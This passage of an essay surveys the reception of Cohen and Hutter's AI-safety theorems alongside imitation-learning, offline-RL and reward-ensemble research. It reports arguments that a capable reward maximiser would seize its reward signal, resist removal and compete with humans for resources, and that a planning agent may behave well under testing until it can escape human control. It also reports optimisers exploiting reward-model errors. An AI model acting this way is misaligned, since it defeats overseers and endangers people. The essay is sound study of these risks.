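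The two papers that Cohen didn't co-write are still connected to him through Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both of them and the UAI 2025 paper. Cohen moved to Russell's university, Berkeley. The JMLR editor for the 2026 paper was Laurent Orseau, who had written with Hutter on corrupted rewards. That connection makes the paper weaker evidence of outside interest, though such connections are normal in a small field and don't suggest favouritism. The imitation paper by Cohen and colleagues had an editor with less connection to the group, Joelle Pineau, a reinforcement learning researcher at McGill University and Meta. JMLR received it in June 2021 and published it in September 2022.

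Safety researchers did not always pay much attention either. Many of them discuss new work on the Alignment Forum, where the post announcing Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has one comment, a summary by Rohin Shah.

Hutter's wider theory has spread further than the safety theorems. Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, extend AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as the world's responses, because they want a theory of agents that learn alongside other learners. Most reinforcement learning assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed, which is false when it contains other agents that are also changing. Bayesian prediction in general environments doesn't need that assumption. In their introduction, they credit Hutter, Leike and others for AIXI and for hypothesis classes that can contain other such agents, but they cite none of the safety theorems there, although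 Hutter is one of the paper's thirteen authors.

### Imitation theory kept the restarts

The JMLR paper's natural readers are theorists of imitation learning, who also study how closely a learner can match an expert. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) reconsider the old result that errors can grow with the square of an episode's length. They study behaviour cloning, in which the learner fits a policy to recorded demonstrations without querying the expert.

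Let $H$ be the length of an episode, $n$ the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies under consideration. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the older analysis bounds the reward the learner loses at about $H^2\log|\Pi|/n$. Foster and colleagues prove a bound of about $H\log|\Pi|/n$ for deterministic experts when the same policy applies at every step. With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 100 steps, the bound falls from about 14 to 0.14, out of a possible reward of 100. The improvement comes from training with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the expert's actions.

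This theorem needs many separate demonstrations. If the expert acts in a single episode that never restarts, $n$ is 1, and with three or more policies the bound is larger than the greatest possible loss. The JMLR paper was written for this case. Foster and colleagues don't mention that paper in their introduction, which traces the field from Ross and Bagnell onwards.

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) is closer to the cautious imitator, because its learner selects when to query a noisy expert for the right action. The paper proves that with such an expert, learning from recorded demonstrations alone can require exponentially more data than learning by querying, as episodes get longer. In the experiments, the learner performed as well as methods that always query the expert, with far fewer queries. But it too works in episodes of fixed length, so it can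 learn from mistakes that an agent without restarts could not undo.

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, drop the assumption that the learner is able to copy the expert at all. A robot may lack a person's sense of touch, for instance, and so be unable to push a peg into a hole as the person did. They prove that a learner that knows how the environment works can still lose little if some policy available to it comes close to the expert's. The loss is at most

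$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\lVert d^{\pi}-d^{\pi_E}\rVert_1,$$

plus an error that shrinks with more demonstrations. Here $d^\pi$ describes how often policy $\pi$ reaches each situation and takes each action, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a distance of 0.001, the first term is 0.3, out of a maximum total reward of 100. The JMLR theorems have no such gradual decline, and guarantee nothing unless some model in the class matches the demonstrator exactly.

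The more practical algorithms of Espinosa-Dice and colleagues rely on restarts even more than usual, since they place the learner directly in situations from the expert's demonstrations. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues don't mention the JMLR paper in their survey of related work. Two omissions don't establish that the whole field ignores it, but both papers work on problems where the JMLR paper's main advantage, doing without restarts, doesn't help.

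### Pessimism for another reason

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning took up pessimism in the same months as Cohen and Hutter. In this setting, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try actions itself. For example, a hospital might want to use its past records to find a better treatment policy without experimenting on patients.

The difficulty is that an average based on few records can be high by chance. Suppose the records contain 400 uses of one treatment, with an average result of 0.60, and four uses of another, with an average of 0.75. An agent that trusts the averages chooses the second treatment, though its better results may only be luck. If there are thousands of rarely tried options, some will have very high averages by chance, and an agent that picks the highest average will choose one of them. An online learner would discover the error by trying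 the second treatment again, which an offline learner can't do.

The usual solution is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty. If the penalty is one over the square root of the number of trials, the first treatment scores 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 and the second 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. In December 2020, Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang proved that an agent that plans with such penalties loses at most

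$$2\;\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\Big]$$

by comparison with the best policy $\pi^*$. $\Gamma_h$ is the penalty at step $h$, and must be large enough to cover the estimate's likely error. The bound counts only the uncertainty that the best policy would meet, so the data can be poor everywhere else. If the best policy takes ten steps and each has a penalty of 0.02, the loss is at most 0.4.

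In May 2020, Rahul Kidambi and colleagues introduced MOReL, an algorithm that closely resembles a construction in the COLT paper's proof. MOReL trains several models of the environment on recorded data. Where the models disagree too much, it treats the situation as unknown and assumes that entering it leads to a permanent halt with a low reward. The proof for the pessimistic agent uses a copy of the true environment that gives zero reward forever after an unprecedented event. MOReL runs on ordinary computers and controls simulated walking robots. Cohen had announced the pessimistic agent in February 2020, and the COLT paper followed that summer, so the two groups probably arrived at the idea independently.

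Researchers in offline reinforcement learning adopted pessimism to stop an agent from exploiting errors in its estimates, and most of their benchmarks contain no catastrophes. Their agents learn only from data collected in advance and have no mentor. The COLT theorem covers an agent that keeps acting and learning, and it limits the chance of specific events over the agent's whole life. It gives no rate, so an offline researcher can't use it to work out how much data a policy needs.

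Russell is a personal link here too. In 2021 he co-wrote a widely read paper with Paria Rashidinejad and others that connected pessimism in offline reinforcement learning with imitation learning.

### Ensembles and unknown unknowns

In 2023, Thomas Coste, Usman Anwar, Robert Kirk and David Krueger also applied the rule of trusting the worst of several models to training language models. They trained several reward models from different random starting points on the same preference data, which came from a larger reward model standing in for human raters. They then optimised a language model against the lowest score, or against the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. When the system picked the best of many sampled answers, both methods nearly eliminated the usual problem of scores rising while the answers get worse by the larger model's standard. For reinforcement learning, combining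 an ensemble with a small KL penalty worked best.

This applies the pessimistic agent's minimum to rewards, but without the reason to expect that the set contains a correct model. Later in 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that all the reward models in an ensemble can make the same mistake, and that taking the minimum then does not stop an optimiser from exploiting it. Coste and colleagues had a safety motive, so their work would not count as uptake outside AI safety even if it had drawn on the theorems.

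*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen et al., 2025) also uses an ensemble of neural networks to represent uncertainty about the reward. Its agent considers $N$ possible reward functions and prepares for the worst $k$ of them. The agent behaved cautiously in every task tested, without being told what was dangerous in it. Cohen and Hutter wanted something similar, an agent that avoids disasters nobody has listed. The paper's evidence is experimental, and it has no theorem covering the agent's whole lifetime.

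A more surprising omission is in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (2025), which is on the same subject as the COLT paper. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues argue there that machine learning neglects unknown unknowns. Their main concept comes from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, which has known or measurable odds, from uncertainty, where nobody can assign a probability. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the world after training will resemble the world during training. Even safe reinforcement learning, they write, generally requires an experimenter to anticipate how the environment might vary and which risks matter.

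They take biological evolution as their model of success. European zebra mussels, for example, reached the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the 1980s and thrived in conditions they had never met. Evolution keeps producing varied organisms, and those that cannot cope with new conditions die out, so the survivors have passed tests that nobody designed. Most machine learning developers instead collect every situation they can think of, train one policy on all of them and hope that it generalises.

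The paper's bibliography has no work with Cohen or Hutter as first author, though pessimism about unknown unknowns seems an obvious proposal to discuss here. The paper does object that Bayesian methods must define the space of hypotheses in advance, and this objection applies to the pessimistic agent. Cohen and Hutter would answer by including every hypothesis that a computer program can express within some limit. That weakens the objection in theory, but no real system could use such a class, and a system with a shorter list would again miss whatever its designers left out.

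Lehman and colleagues also recommend that a system recognise unfamiliar situations while running and adapt to them, and they list a general fear of the unknown among the traits that help animals survive. The two groups agree on a good deal but differ on whether mathematics can help, since Lehman and colleagues suspect that robustness to the unknown may be impossible to formalise.

### The argument about reward

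In the group's best-known safety paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (*AI Magazine*, 2022), Cohen, Hutter and the Oxford machine learning professor Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently capable reward maximiser would probably seize control of its reward. The paper contains no major theorem. Cohen and colleagues made an earlier version of the argument, about AIXI, in 2021.

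In the paper's main example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that the reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that it is the number in front of the camera. The agent can find out which is right by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

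Suppose the agent gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, usually earns 0.8 per step and has 1,000 steps left. It gives up at most one step's reward by running the test. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent can earn 1 on each of the remaining 999 steps, a gain of about 200. The expected gain from the test is therefore about 100, so the agent runs it. The camera hypothesis is in fact right, because the camera sends the reward.

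The agent then has a reason to keep the paper there permanently and to stop anyone from removing it. More resources could always make interference a little less likely, however safe the agent's position already is. The authors conclude that the agent would compete with people for the energy and other resources they need to live, and would probably win.

The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
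2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses is cheap.
5. With enough possible actions, the agent can probably achieve anything that theory does not rule out.
6. An advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents at any game it is possible to win.

Much of the group's technical work can be read as an attempt to make one of these assumptions false. BoMAI penalizes memory use to create a bias against the camera hypothesis. The pessimistic agent does not run the test, because it plans for the worst case. An imitator has no reward to seize. The argument therefore applies to agents built without such protection. Its fifth and sixth assumptions are the hardest to check, because they concern abilities no one has observed.

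The alignment researcher Alex Turner had already raised a different objection in a forum essay in July 2022. He argued that reward is not the goal a trained system ends up with. During training, reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, and the resulting network may have no goal that refers to reward. This is a good objection to applying the paper's argument to every system trained by reinforcement learning, but it has less force against the kind of agent the paper describes, which explicitly predicts its future reward and plans to maximise it.

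Press coverage left out the conditions. In September 2022, *Vice* ran the headline "Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity". Google replied that DeepMind was not involved in the work, that Hutter had done it at the Australian National University, and that the affiliation printed in the journal was an error.

In January 2023, Cohen and Osborne gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in London. Cohen compared the agent to a dog trained with treats that finds the treat cupboard, and told the members that superhuman AI could kill everyone. British newspapers reported the warning widely. Two months later, an open letter signed by more than 30,000 people called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems. Its first footnote lists the *AI Magazine* paper among research on AI's risks, but the letter cites it only to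 support a general statement about risk and does not use the details of its argument.

### From theorems to regulation

Cohen next wrote for policymakers. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* appeared in *Science* in April 2024, with Bengio, Russell and the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield as co-authors. It concerns long-term planning agents, which choose plans by estimating how well each would serve a goal over a long period.

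Regulators usually ask companies to test a dangerous product before they sell it. The article argues that this cannot work for a sufficiently capable planning agent. If the test gives the agent no real opportunity to escape human control, the agent may recognise this and behave well until it has one, so passing the test would not show that it is safe. If the test does give it such an opportunity, the test itself is unacceptably dangerous.

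The authors therefore recommend that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable planning agents and control the resources needed to build them. Regulators would estimate which combinations of computing power, data and methods could produce dangerous abilities, and developers would have to report relevant systems. This approach doesn't rely on testing the agent's behaviour, but it depends heavily on the estimates being accurate. A limit on computing power becomes too loose when better algorithms need less of it, and a very low limit would cover many harmless systems.

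Hutter was not an author of the *Science* article, and it contains no proofs. But Cohen and Hutter use its distinction between planning agents and other systems when they ask regulators to treat imitation learners separately.

Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the most cited scientists in any field, also adopted part of the technical programme. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Cohen co-wrote, proposes Scientist AI as an alternative to agents that pursue goals. One part of the system would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Both would consider several explanations instead of relying on one. Scientist AI could speed up research or act as a guardrail for another system. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit with about $30 million in funding, to develop the idea.

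Scientist AI has much in common with the group's agents, including its Bayesian treatment of competing theories and its caution when those theories disagree. But none of the theorems covers the errors its neural networks would make. Bengio and Russell came to the group's work through direct collaboration with Cohen, so their support is better evidence of its standing with two leading researchers than of independent uptake.

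### Why so few outside readers?

Citing authors give some support to the explanation that nobody can run these agents. Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian inference because it requires so much computation, and they knew of only two earlier theoretical papers on irreversible mistakes that did not use it. But theorists do not always require practical algorithms. One method that Espinosa-Dice and colleagues analyse needs complete knowledge of how the environment works, and nobody could run the universal agents of Meulemans and colleagues either.

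The JMLR paper's realizability assumption explains less about its reception than one might expect, because much of imitation theory relies on the same assumption. Foster and colleagues call it standard and use it for their main results. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call it impractical, but they are criticizing a long list of mainstream papers that rely on it.

The lack of useful rates is a better explanation. Foster and colleagues study how many demonstrations a learner needs, and researchers working on offline pessimism study how much recorded data it needs. The COLT paper gives no rate, and the JMLR paper's bounds are far too loose to answer such questions. Plaut and colleagues also object to how earlier theorems measure regret.

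None of these authors complains about notation, but the unfamiliar setting may still affect how often the work is cited. Two papers in Exaly's list allow a rough test. Lattimore and Hutter presented their theorems on asymptotic optimality at the conference on Algorithmic Learning Theory in 2011, and a result on finite Markov decision processes there in 2012. By 2024 the first paper had 10 citations and the second had 67. The second answered a question that many people were already asking, which was how long an agent takes to become nearly optimal in the standard model. But the 2017 paper on Thompson sampling had 58 citations, even though it is about general environments. Thompson sampling was already popular in simpler settings, so researchers had a reason to read about it in an unfamiliar one.
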